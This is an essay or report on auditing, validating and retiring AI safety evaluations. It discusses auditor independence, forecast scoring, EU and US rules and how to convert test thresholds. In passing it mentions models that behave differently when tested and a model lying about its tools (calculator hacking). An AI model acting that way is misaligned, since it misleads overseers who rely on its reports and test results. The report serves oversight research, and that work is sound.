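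Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are worth running even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but that developers shouldn't then use the results to argue that a model is safe. They also suggest that regulators could halt the development of high-risk systems if the assumptions don't hold with very high probability. They believe several of these assumptions can't currently be justified for AI acting on its own, so this rule would probably stop frontier development now. A lab that can't rule out a danger may still be able to reduce it by restricting access, monitoring use or adding safeguards, so someone can accept their view of the evidence without accepting a halt. The lab would also need evidence that those measures are good enough.

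The opposing view is that labs cannot meet this burden, and that most of the resulting safeguards and delays fall on harmless models. In the worked example, 950 of the 1,000 models are safe, and the lab has to protect or delay all of them. Barnett and Thiergart partly support the first objection in their other paper on evaluations, where they argue that a model's failure on a test can never establish an upper limit on its abilities.

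But labs can meet the burden for some kinds of harm. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers, and asks how far this should shift belief from one harm rate towards a rate half as high. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their earlier value, which makes it stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts the odds only to about three-quarters. This assumes that the prompts resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when tested. Under those assumptions, tests of a practical size can reassure labs about common faults. They mostly can't do so for rare catastrophes, and the great harm a mistake could do there is a good reason to leave the burden where it is.

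When a test is used as an alarm, anyone who wants to drop it or dismiss its result should have to justify doing so. A missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, which usually takes up some staff time and causes a delay. A result can be worth following up even if the test has no proven record, because one confirmed case of dangerous behaviour is informative whatever the test's average accuracy.

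The argument against this is that false alarms would pile up. If a lab ran ten independent tests, each with a specificity of 0.9, about 65% of safe models would set off at least one. After repeated false alarms, staff may stop taking the tests seriously, which would leave them with no protective value. A lab should therefore need less evidence to stop using a test as an alarm than to claim that a model is safe. It should be enough to show, from records that cover more than the latest model, either that the test hasn't found anything the lab's other tests missed or that following up its alarms takes investigators away from better alarms.

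## Who should check evaluations, and what would make labs act on the findings?

The lab that uses an evaluation is usually the only organisation with the data needed to judge how well it predicts. Outsiders examine frontier models but seldom the evaluations themselves.

### Auditing the test instead of the model

Auditing an evaluation means checking whether its results justify the decisions a lab bases on them, which is different from auditing a model by using evaluations to find out whether it is dangerous. The two audits can reach different answers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it separately rated Anthropic's reasoning, its presentation of the evidence and the truth of its conclusion, so METR could accept the conclusion without accepting the argument for it.

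A full audit would have about five steps.

| Step | What the auditor does | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Lists the decisions that rely on the score, the models tested and the settings | Records of decisions, results for unreleased models |
| Items | Checks a random sample of tasks for errors, shortcuts and leaked answers | The tasks, access to training data |
| Grading | Has other people grade a sample of answers again without seeing the first grades | Full transcripts |
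| Outcomes | Compares scores with behaviour in use, human trials or incidents | Usage records, monitoring logs, incident reports |
| Findings | Judges each use of the score separately | All of the above |

The sample should include tasks that models usually passed, which OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did not, because lax tests are more likely to turn up among them. If an auditor checks 100 tasks at random and finds no faults, the share of faulty tasks is probably below 3%.

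Regrading replies matters most when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its replies, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the good replies. The measured rate is then 1.9%, and just over half of the flagged replies are fine. If the next model misbehaves half as often, the measured rate falls by only about a quarter.

The findings should be specific. For example, an auditor might conclude that a test can rank a lab's last three models but can't support a claim that the newest one is safe. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) could serve as a checklist for the earlier steps, because it collects good practices for designing, implementing, running and documenting both benchmarks and human trials. But a test could meet all of them and still predict badly, so the auditor still has to compare its predictions with outcomes.

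Labs hold almost everything in the last column of the table, and they have some good reasons not to publish it. Usage records contain private conversations, questions about weapons could help an attacker, and published tasks can end up in training data. Labs also want to protect trade secrets, and some would rather not reveal that a test is weak. But an auditor can sometimes check the data without taking it away. The lab could let the auditor work inside the company, as in Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, or run the auditor's code on its own records and return only the totals. If the lab runs the code, the auditor also needs a way to check that no records are missing.

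Auditing an evaluation may require more access than auditing a model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of the access that the EU's code of practice asks labs to give outside evaluators, including a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with this access can test the model thoroughly but can't learn how it behaved with real users. Incident investigations could supply some of that information. In July 2026, METR set out what questions outsiders should answer after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, what access they might need and how they should share the results.

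### Scoring a lab's forecasts

In a personal view published by GovAI, Chan proposed prediction evaluations, which would score a developer's forecasts of how its model will do on a regulator's unseen tests. If the forecasts are poor, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

The developer could cheat by secretly running the new tests before making its predictions. To prevent this, Chan suggests that the developer make its predictions in a monitored setting, with limits on time, computing power, access to the model and information about the tests. If these limits are too strict, even a well-understood model would be impossible to predict.

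A developer can predict test results well without having learned anything from its evaluations. In Chan's example, the developer answers yes or no for each test, and a score near 50% suggests poor understanding. But if the model passes 40 of 50 tests, a developer that predicts a pass every time scores 80%. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which is better than comparing its score with 50%.

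Asking for probabilities would help too. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

B = Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² / N

Lower is better. Suppose the control group gives each of the 50 tests an 80% chance of a pass. The developer, relying on its evaluation, gives 25 tests a 90% chance and the other 25 a 70% chance.

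| Forecast | Passes in each group of 25 | Right if answering yes or no | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | Any split of the 40 | 80% | 0.160 |
| Developer with an uninformative evaluation | 20 and 20 | 80% | 0.170 |
| Developer with an informative evaluation | 24 and 16 | 80% | 0.138 |

Yes-or-no forecasts can't distinguish these cases, because everyone would predict a pass on every test. The Brier score shows that the uninformative evaluation made the developer's forecast slightly worse than the control group's.

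A regulator may worry more about developers underestimating a danger than overestimating it. Chan warns that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate, and suggests also judging the reasoning behind a forecast or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. It may be simpler to use a score such as the Brier score, which gives developers the best expected result when they report the probability they believe, and to be cautious when deciding what probability of danger requires protections.

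Labs could also register forecasts of real behaviour without waiting for a regulator. Before a release, a lab would record how often it expects the model to lie about its tools, which evaluation the forecast comes from, and when and how it will measure the real rate. Williams and colleagues did most of this for GPT-5.4, which made their 21-fold error on calculator hacking hard to explain away. If a lab did this for several models, and the previous model's rate kept predicting the real rate better than the evaluation did, everyone could see that the evaluation was a poor guide to that behaviour.

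A lab that wants to keep a forecast secret at first could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a code that lets others confirm later that the text hasn't changed. The lab would also have to say how many forecasts it had registered. Otherwise it could register twenty and reveal only the best five.

Registered forecasts would reveal much less about rare catastrophes. If one lab puts the chance of a disaster this year at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, both will score almost perfectly after a year without one. Labs would have to forecast something more common instead, such as the number of serious attacks that their safeguards block.

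### Who could do the audit

No available auditor combines full access, the right skills and independence.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Complete | Knows the model and test best, but may lack experts in measurement | Lowest |
| A paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Often high, but few people are qualified | Depends on who chooses it, pays it and controls publication |
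| A government institute | Depends on law or agreement, and may include secret information | Strong where the state has expertise, as in weapons | Independent of the lab, but open to political pressure |
| A standards body | Usually little | Good at defining methods, but slow | Depends on how many seats the labs hold |

A lab should do the routine checks because it can easily examine every test. A standards body is better suited to defining a sound audit than to carrying one out. Either an outside evaluator or a government institute should check the tests that matter most to a release.

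A government institute could keep test questions secret and so out of training data. Constantin reported that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. But outsiders can't check whether a classified test predicts anything, so the institute would also need an auditor. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that, under a separate voluntary framework, companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. That may be enough time to test a model, but a validity study also has to follow what happens after release.

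Besides paying an outside evaluator, a lab can influence it by controlling what it publishes. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review of Anthropic's report to the company before publishing it. Anthropic could remove sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication. A reviewer in that position might soften a criticism to get it published, and readers would see only the reviews that labs had allowed.

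The terms also gave METR some protection. It could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. It could also indicate where Anthropic had removed anything, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR (2026) published the original review next to the updated one, so readers could see a criticism that it later dropped because it expected Anthropic to correct the error. METR describes the arrangement as a pilot and aims to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

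The review was critical, which is some evidence that the veto did little harm in this case. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a review threatened a release. This one began on 6 March and came out on 8 May, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead given a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and a second team sometimes checked their readings. Auditors under the usual system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when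 the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. Emissions are also much easier to remeasure than the validity of a safety evaluation. Still, the usual system in Gujarat, in which each company hires its own auditor, looks a lot like the one AI labs are now adopting.

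### What current rules require

Of the main rules in Europe and the United States, the EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring that evaluations predict something. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet the safety requirements of the EU AI Act. METR's (2025) outline of a framework drawn partly from the code includes scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold outside the test, which is close to predictive validity. But the code doesn't set a minimum for external validity, so a lab and a regulator could disagree about whether a test is good enough.

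The code is stricter about how labs run their tests. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a requirement to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to match them to what a realistic attacker could do. This should lead to fewer falsely reassuring scores.

Labs that sign the code must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the judgment of similar safety rests partly on comparable benchmark scores. A lab could therefore use weak benchmarks to avoid an outside evaluation that might have revealed the benchmarks' flaws.

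Developers can choose another way to comply with the Act, but the Act itself is binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the European Commission could demand information, seek access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary by the Commission's Joint Research Centre of the review by Eriksson and colleagues, goes further and concludes that policymakers should help to assess which benchmarks people can trust.

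The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far they involved outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a lab to show that its evaluations predict harm.

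California's law might put indirect pressure on labs to retire bad tests. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a lab knew that a test couldn't rule out a danger but kept saying that it did, the lab would struggle to argue that it acted in good faith. This reading of the law is untested, and if it's right, the law could also discourage labs from checking their tests.

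The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and oversight by an independent board committee.

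The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post in December 2026. So they may hire the auditors a month before they settle the standards. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

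How much the accord improves the validity of evaluations depends on what auditors count as a working control. The commitments leave open whether an auditor must check that the lab's tests predict anything, or only that the lab ran them on schedule and followed up the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges that the accord contains a "giant loophole". Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but a lab that chooses its own auditor and helps set the standards does have plenty of room to get an easy audit.

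### What would make labs act

A thorough audit can change nothing, as the polygraph reviews showed. Five incentives might make labs more likely to act on an audit's findings, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Funding for validation studies has the most direct support, since the few that exist have produced information nobody had before. For example, the laboratory trial with novices surprised most experts and cost little by the standards of a company that trains frontier models. There is some evidence from medicine that such results change behaviour, since doctors prescribed far fewer of the drugs tested in CAST after its results came out. A lab that pays for a study may be tempted to withhold a bad result, so it would be better for labs to pay into a common fund that registers each study before it starts and publishes every result.

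Staw's experiment on sunk costs indirectly supports separating the people who own a test from those who decide on a release. A test's builders should supply evidence about its faults, but someone else should decide whether to keep it. That person shouldn't be responsible for the release date either, because a manager who wants to ship a model has a reason to keep a lenient test. No lab has published a comparison of decisions made with and without this separation.

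A separate body also has to use its powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it hadn't and thought it should at least request one next time. Requiring an outside review of every such report would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to seem distrustful by asking for one.

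Rewards for finding flaws work in software, where companies have long paid outsiders to report security holes. Evaluations need something similar, because building a new benchmark brings more credit than maintaining an old one. But rewards also attract worthless reports. The maintainers of curl ended their bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of them, many written by AI. A lab could limit this by paying only for faults that a second person confirms, and by paying more for those that would have changed a decision. It should pay the same whether a fault makes models look too dangerous or too safe, because otherwise it will mostly hear about the kind it prefers.

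Labs might disclose more failed tests if doing so carried less risk. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. People in aviation send the system tens of thousands of reports a year, so they do use such protection, though it's unclear how many would have reported without it. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to punish a lab for having relied on a test in good faith, as long as the lab reports the failure promptly and reviews every decision that depended on the test. The promise shouldn't cover a lab that keeps using the test for the same purpose.

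Public lists of retired benchmarks have the weakest evidence behind them. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that governments, industry groups or public-interest bodies keep these lists and give reasons for each entry. Independent experts would review the decisions, and a benchmark's developers could appeal. In the EU, the AI Office could run the list for dangerous capabilities and require companies to update their published reports after a benchmark is added.

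A list would at least reach people who had missed the original criticism. Anthropic's September 2026 system card no longer included SWE-bench Verified, seven months after OpenAI publicly abandoned it. This fits the idea that a clear public notice can work, but it is only one case, and in medicine, authors kept citing claims for years after large trials had contradicted them.

A list can also direct people to the wrong replacement. In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues illustrated their proposal with an imaginary notice retiring the original SWE-bench from that November and recommending SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date. Anyone who runs a list should therefore audit a replacement as carefully as the benchmark being retired, or not recommend one.

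San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that regulators could keep models off the market if developers had tested them on retired benchmarks. That might speed up the retirement of a flawed coding benchmark, but it would be a mistake for dangerous-capability evaluations, because it would punish labs for running old tests that can still detect signs of danger, even if passing them is no longer good evidence of safety.

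## How can an evaluation be retired without losing its warning?

After deciding to retire an evaluation, a lab still has to tell the people who rely on it, relate the old scores to those of any new test, and revisit the decisions that depended on it. If the lab does this badly, it may miss a danger the old test could still detect, or keep repeating a safety claim after losing the evidence for it.

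### Assessment, reporting and notification

San Joaquin and colleagues divide retiring a benchmark into three phases. In the assessment phase, someone regularly checks how close scores are to the ceiling, reads new criticism of the benchmark, consults its users and decides which parts still work. If a government body or industry group makes the decision, it should name a contact, set a timetable for appeals and let the developers propose repairing the benchmark instead of fully withdrawing it.

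In the reporting phase, whoever decided to retire the benchmark explains the evidence, the benchmark's remaining uses, the date of the change and how to interpret old results. People may still need the benchmark for research or a legal investigation, so someone has to archive it and control access. In the notification phase, a notice appears wherever the developers published the benchmark, marked as clearly as a journal marks a retracted paper. Users whose evaluations may no longer be valid should also be notified directly.

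A corrected benchmark needs a new version number, shown beside every result, or readers won't know which test a model took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, labels both versions of its test and links to the raw data.

Sometimes a benchmark's makers are no longer available to retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that built a test of chemical synthesis and then ran out of money. A safety institute asks the group to retire the test, waits for a set period without a reply, and retires it itself. In another scenario, the institute thinks the matter is urgent, so it retires the test first and tells the group later. The group appeals and produces a corrected version, and the institute directs readers to the new version. An outside body can retire a public benchmark this way, but only the lab can stop relying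 on a private one, so each private test should have a named owner, and the lab should name a new one when that person leaves.

Labs would need to change this process in two ways. First, they should stop treating a low score as reassuring as soon as they learn that it isn't. The sample notices by San Joaquin and colleagues take effect three or six months after the announcement, which gives users time to switch benchmarks but is too slow for this purpose. Second, labs should include instructions for handling decisions that relied on old scores. The samples omit this, though they cover whether old scores are still comparable.

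### Running both tests on the same models

Before switching tests, a lab should run the old and new ones on the same models for a while. This overlap shows how much of a change in scores comes from switching tests. Psychometricians call it a single-group design. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, notes that it needs relatively few test takers, but that tiredness or practice from the first test can affect scores on the second. Labs can mostly avoid this by starting the model afresh for each test. They can also have every model answer every question, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) says is rarely feasible with people.

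METR (2026) published an overlap of this kind in January, when it expanded its time-horizon test from 170 to 228 tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The new version lowered the estimate for one GPT-4 model from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The improvement between the two models is therefore 16-fold on the old version and 59-fold on the new one. Comparing the GPT-4 model's old score with GPT-5's new one would give 25-fold, which matches neither version.

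METR changed the software that runs the tests at the same time. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and found that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the change. But it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old scores, partly because some were no longer available. A lab that may want such comparisons later should keep its older models, and the tools they used, in working order.

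### Converting an old threshold

The simplest way to convert scores is linear linking, which matches the two tests' means and standard deviations:

l(x) = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here x is a score on the old test, X, and l(x) is the matching score on the new test, Y. The means (μ) and standard deviations (σ) come from models that took both. Suppose the old test has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and the new one has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. An old threshold of 85 then becomes

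45 + (15/5)(85 − 80) = 60

Both thresholds are one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores follow bell curves, about 16% of models exceed each one, but not necessarily the same models. The formula doesn't include the correlation between the tests, so it would give 60 even if they were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.6, only about 46% of the models above 85 on the old test would be above 60 on the new one, and with a correlation of 0.9, about 73% would be.

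Predicting a model's new score from its old one also requires multiplying the second term by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, models that scored 85 would average 54 on the new test. The makers of the SAT and the ACT warn against confusing conversion with prediction. According to the College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison*, converted scores have the same rank within a group but don't perfectly predict how a student would do on the other test. ACT adds that the conversion tables "do not equate scores".

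Equal positions on two scales need not mean equal danger either. Suppose the old test asks questions about virology and the new one has the model plan laboratory work. If a model becomes useful to an attacker at 45 on the new test, a converted threshold of 60 would clear dangerous models. The lab couldn't discover this from the scores alone, because they don't measure harm. It should set the new threshold from other evidence, such as a human trial. Until it has that evidence, it can investigate any model that exceeds either the old threshold or the converted one.

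Moses lists six requirements for treating two tests' scores as interchangeable, and the first is that both tests measure the same thing. If a lab drops a test because it measures the wrong thing, the replacement should measure something else, so it won't meet this requirement. Linking is therefore more useful for a repaired test, or a harder version of the same one, than for a replacement chosen because the old test predicted badly. *Technical Aspects of Links* (National Research Council, 1999) reports that when Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, it linked the old and new tests in mathematics, reading and language, but that in some other subjects the content differed too much for a link to be meaningful.

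Links also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on a national test with no consequences for schools, probably because teaching had moved towards the state tests. Similarly, if a lab trained its models on tasks resembling one of two linked evaluations, scores would rise more on that evaluation than on the other. In the 1970s, a $1 million federal study linked eight American reading tests, but the results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

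### Why overlap has to start before saturation

Ideally, the overlap begins while the old test still separates the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe scores with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steep the curve is. With α at 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 88% when its capability rises from D to D + 2. The same gain in capability from D + 4 to D + 6 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

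Linking on that flat part of the curve gives absurd results. Suppose a lab's last four models scored 99, 99, 100 and 99 on the old test, and 30, 45, 60 and 75 on the new one. The old scores vary so little that the formula equates one old point with almost 39 new ones, and it converts the threshold of 85 to about −499. Adding older models that scored between 60 and 95 would give a more sensible line, though the old test still couldn't show how the four newest differ.

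Near saturation, scores also depend more on how evaluators analyse them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

Even a well-timed overlap may include too few models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' estimates on METR's two versions. If the new version had changed every estimate by the same proportion, the slope between the old and new estimates on a logarithmic scale would be 1. Costa found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version seems to widen the differences between models. With seven models, Costa could reliably detect only a slope that differed from 1 by about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. Few labs have that many suitable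 models, but they can estimate the slope more precisely with a small number by choosing models that cover the old test's whole range. They should also publish the margin of error with any converted threshold.

### Decisions that relied on the old test

A lab may retire a test without withdrawing the safety claims that relied on it. Suppose a lab thought a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that passing the test cut the odds tenfold. After a pass, it would have estimated the chance at about 0.5% and released the model, because that was below its 1% limit. If the lab later learns that a pass only halves the odds, its estimate should have been about 2.6%, which is above the limit, and the model needed protections.

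The lab should therefore list every model and safety argument that relied on the test, along with any other evidence for each. These invented cases show how the responses might differ:

| Past decision | Other evidence | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Released Model A without safeguards after a low score | None | Add protections now, then reassess |
| Released Model B without safeguards after a low score | A human trial found little benefit to novices | Base the claim on the trial alone, if that is enough |
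| Added safeguards to Model C after a high score | None | Keep them until other evidence shows they are unnecessary |
| Published Model D's weights after a low score | None | Warn users and authorities, because nobody can recall the weights |

The lab also needs to review conclusions that relied on the retired test indirectly. For example, it may have checked a cheaper test against the retired one, or cleared a later model because it resembled Model A.

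Reopening old decisions takes time, and a lab that wants to avoid the work may not retire tests at all. It can limit the work by starting with models that people still use and whose safety claims rest only on the retired test. If the lab still has a model, it can also run newer tests on it.

The EU's code of practice already covers part of this. Developers who sign its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) agree to update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. One of the code's examples is new evidence against the external validity of the model's evaluations. The update must include a log of what changed and why, and developers must give the EU's AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. They also agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least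 ten years after the model's release, which should make it possible to trace an old decision back to a test.

### Protections while there is no successor

If a lab retires a test that suggested a model was safe and has nothing to replace it, the lab should act as though the model might pose the danger the test was supposed to rule out. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that could mean blocking certain requests, limiting some functions to vetted users and monitoring for misuse. For an alignment evaluation, the lab can restrict the systems the model can reach, require a person to approve irreversible actions and monitor the model's work.

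The European Commission's code of practice supports this approach. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. When developers don't find a risk acceptable, they must add protections and assess it again. The second assessment matters because an untested filter may be no more reassuring than the evaluation it replaces.

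Interim protections will burden some harmless models, so the lab should say what evidence would let it lift them, such as a validated replacement for the retired evaluation. A fixed end date would be a mistake because it could arrive without any new evidence. Any proposed replacement needs an audit first, as SWE-bench Pro showed.

### What to publish when the test is hazardous

A lab can usually publish a useful notice about a weapons test without helping an attacker. It can name the affected decision, say how many models the test wrongly cleared, and list the safety claims it is withdrawing. It should withhold the questions, answers and transcripts.

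Explaining the fault takes more care. If models scored low only because they lacked one piece of information, naming it would show an attacker what to look for. In the notice, the lab could disclose that the test left out a stage of the work, but not which stage. Announcing that it can't detect some danger might also attract people who want to exploit that gap, so the lab should put interim protections in place before it publishes.

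Somebody outside the lab should still see the full evidence, because otherwise the lab could cite security to hide an embarrassing mistake. Signatories to the EU code give the AI Office their reports with only the redactions that national security laws require, and publish summaries where necessary. Elsewhere, an independent reviewer could read the full report and confirm that the public version is fair.

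### A model retirement notice

This notice is for an invented evaluation and continues the example of Models A to D. It demotes the test to alarm use.

| Item | Notice |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Virology Troubleshooting Test, version 2.1 |
| Use ended | From 15 January 2027, a score below 85 no longer counts as evidence that a model can't help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. |
| Evidence | The lab trained five models to have a harmless version of this ability. The test cleared three of them. An outside reviewer confirmed the results. |
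| Uses that remain | The lab will keep running the test and investigate any model that scores 85 or more. |
| Effect on past claims | The lab no longer claims that Models A and D lack this ability. It has added safeguards to Model A and warned users of Model D. Its claim about Model B now depends only on a human trial. Model C keeps its safeguards. |
| Successor | None yet. The lab is running a harder test alongside this one, with a provisional alarm threshold of 60. Until it has validated that test, new models will have biology safeguards by default. |
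| Next review | 15 July 2027, or sooner if the lab substantially changes how it trains its models. |
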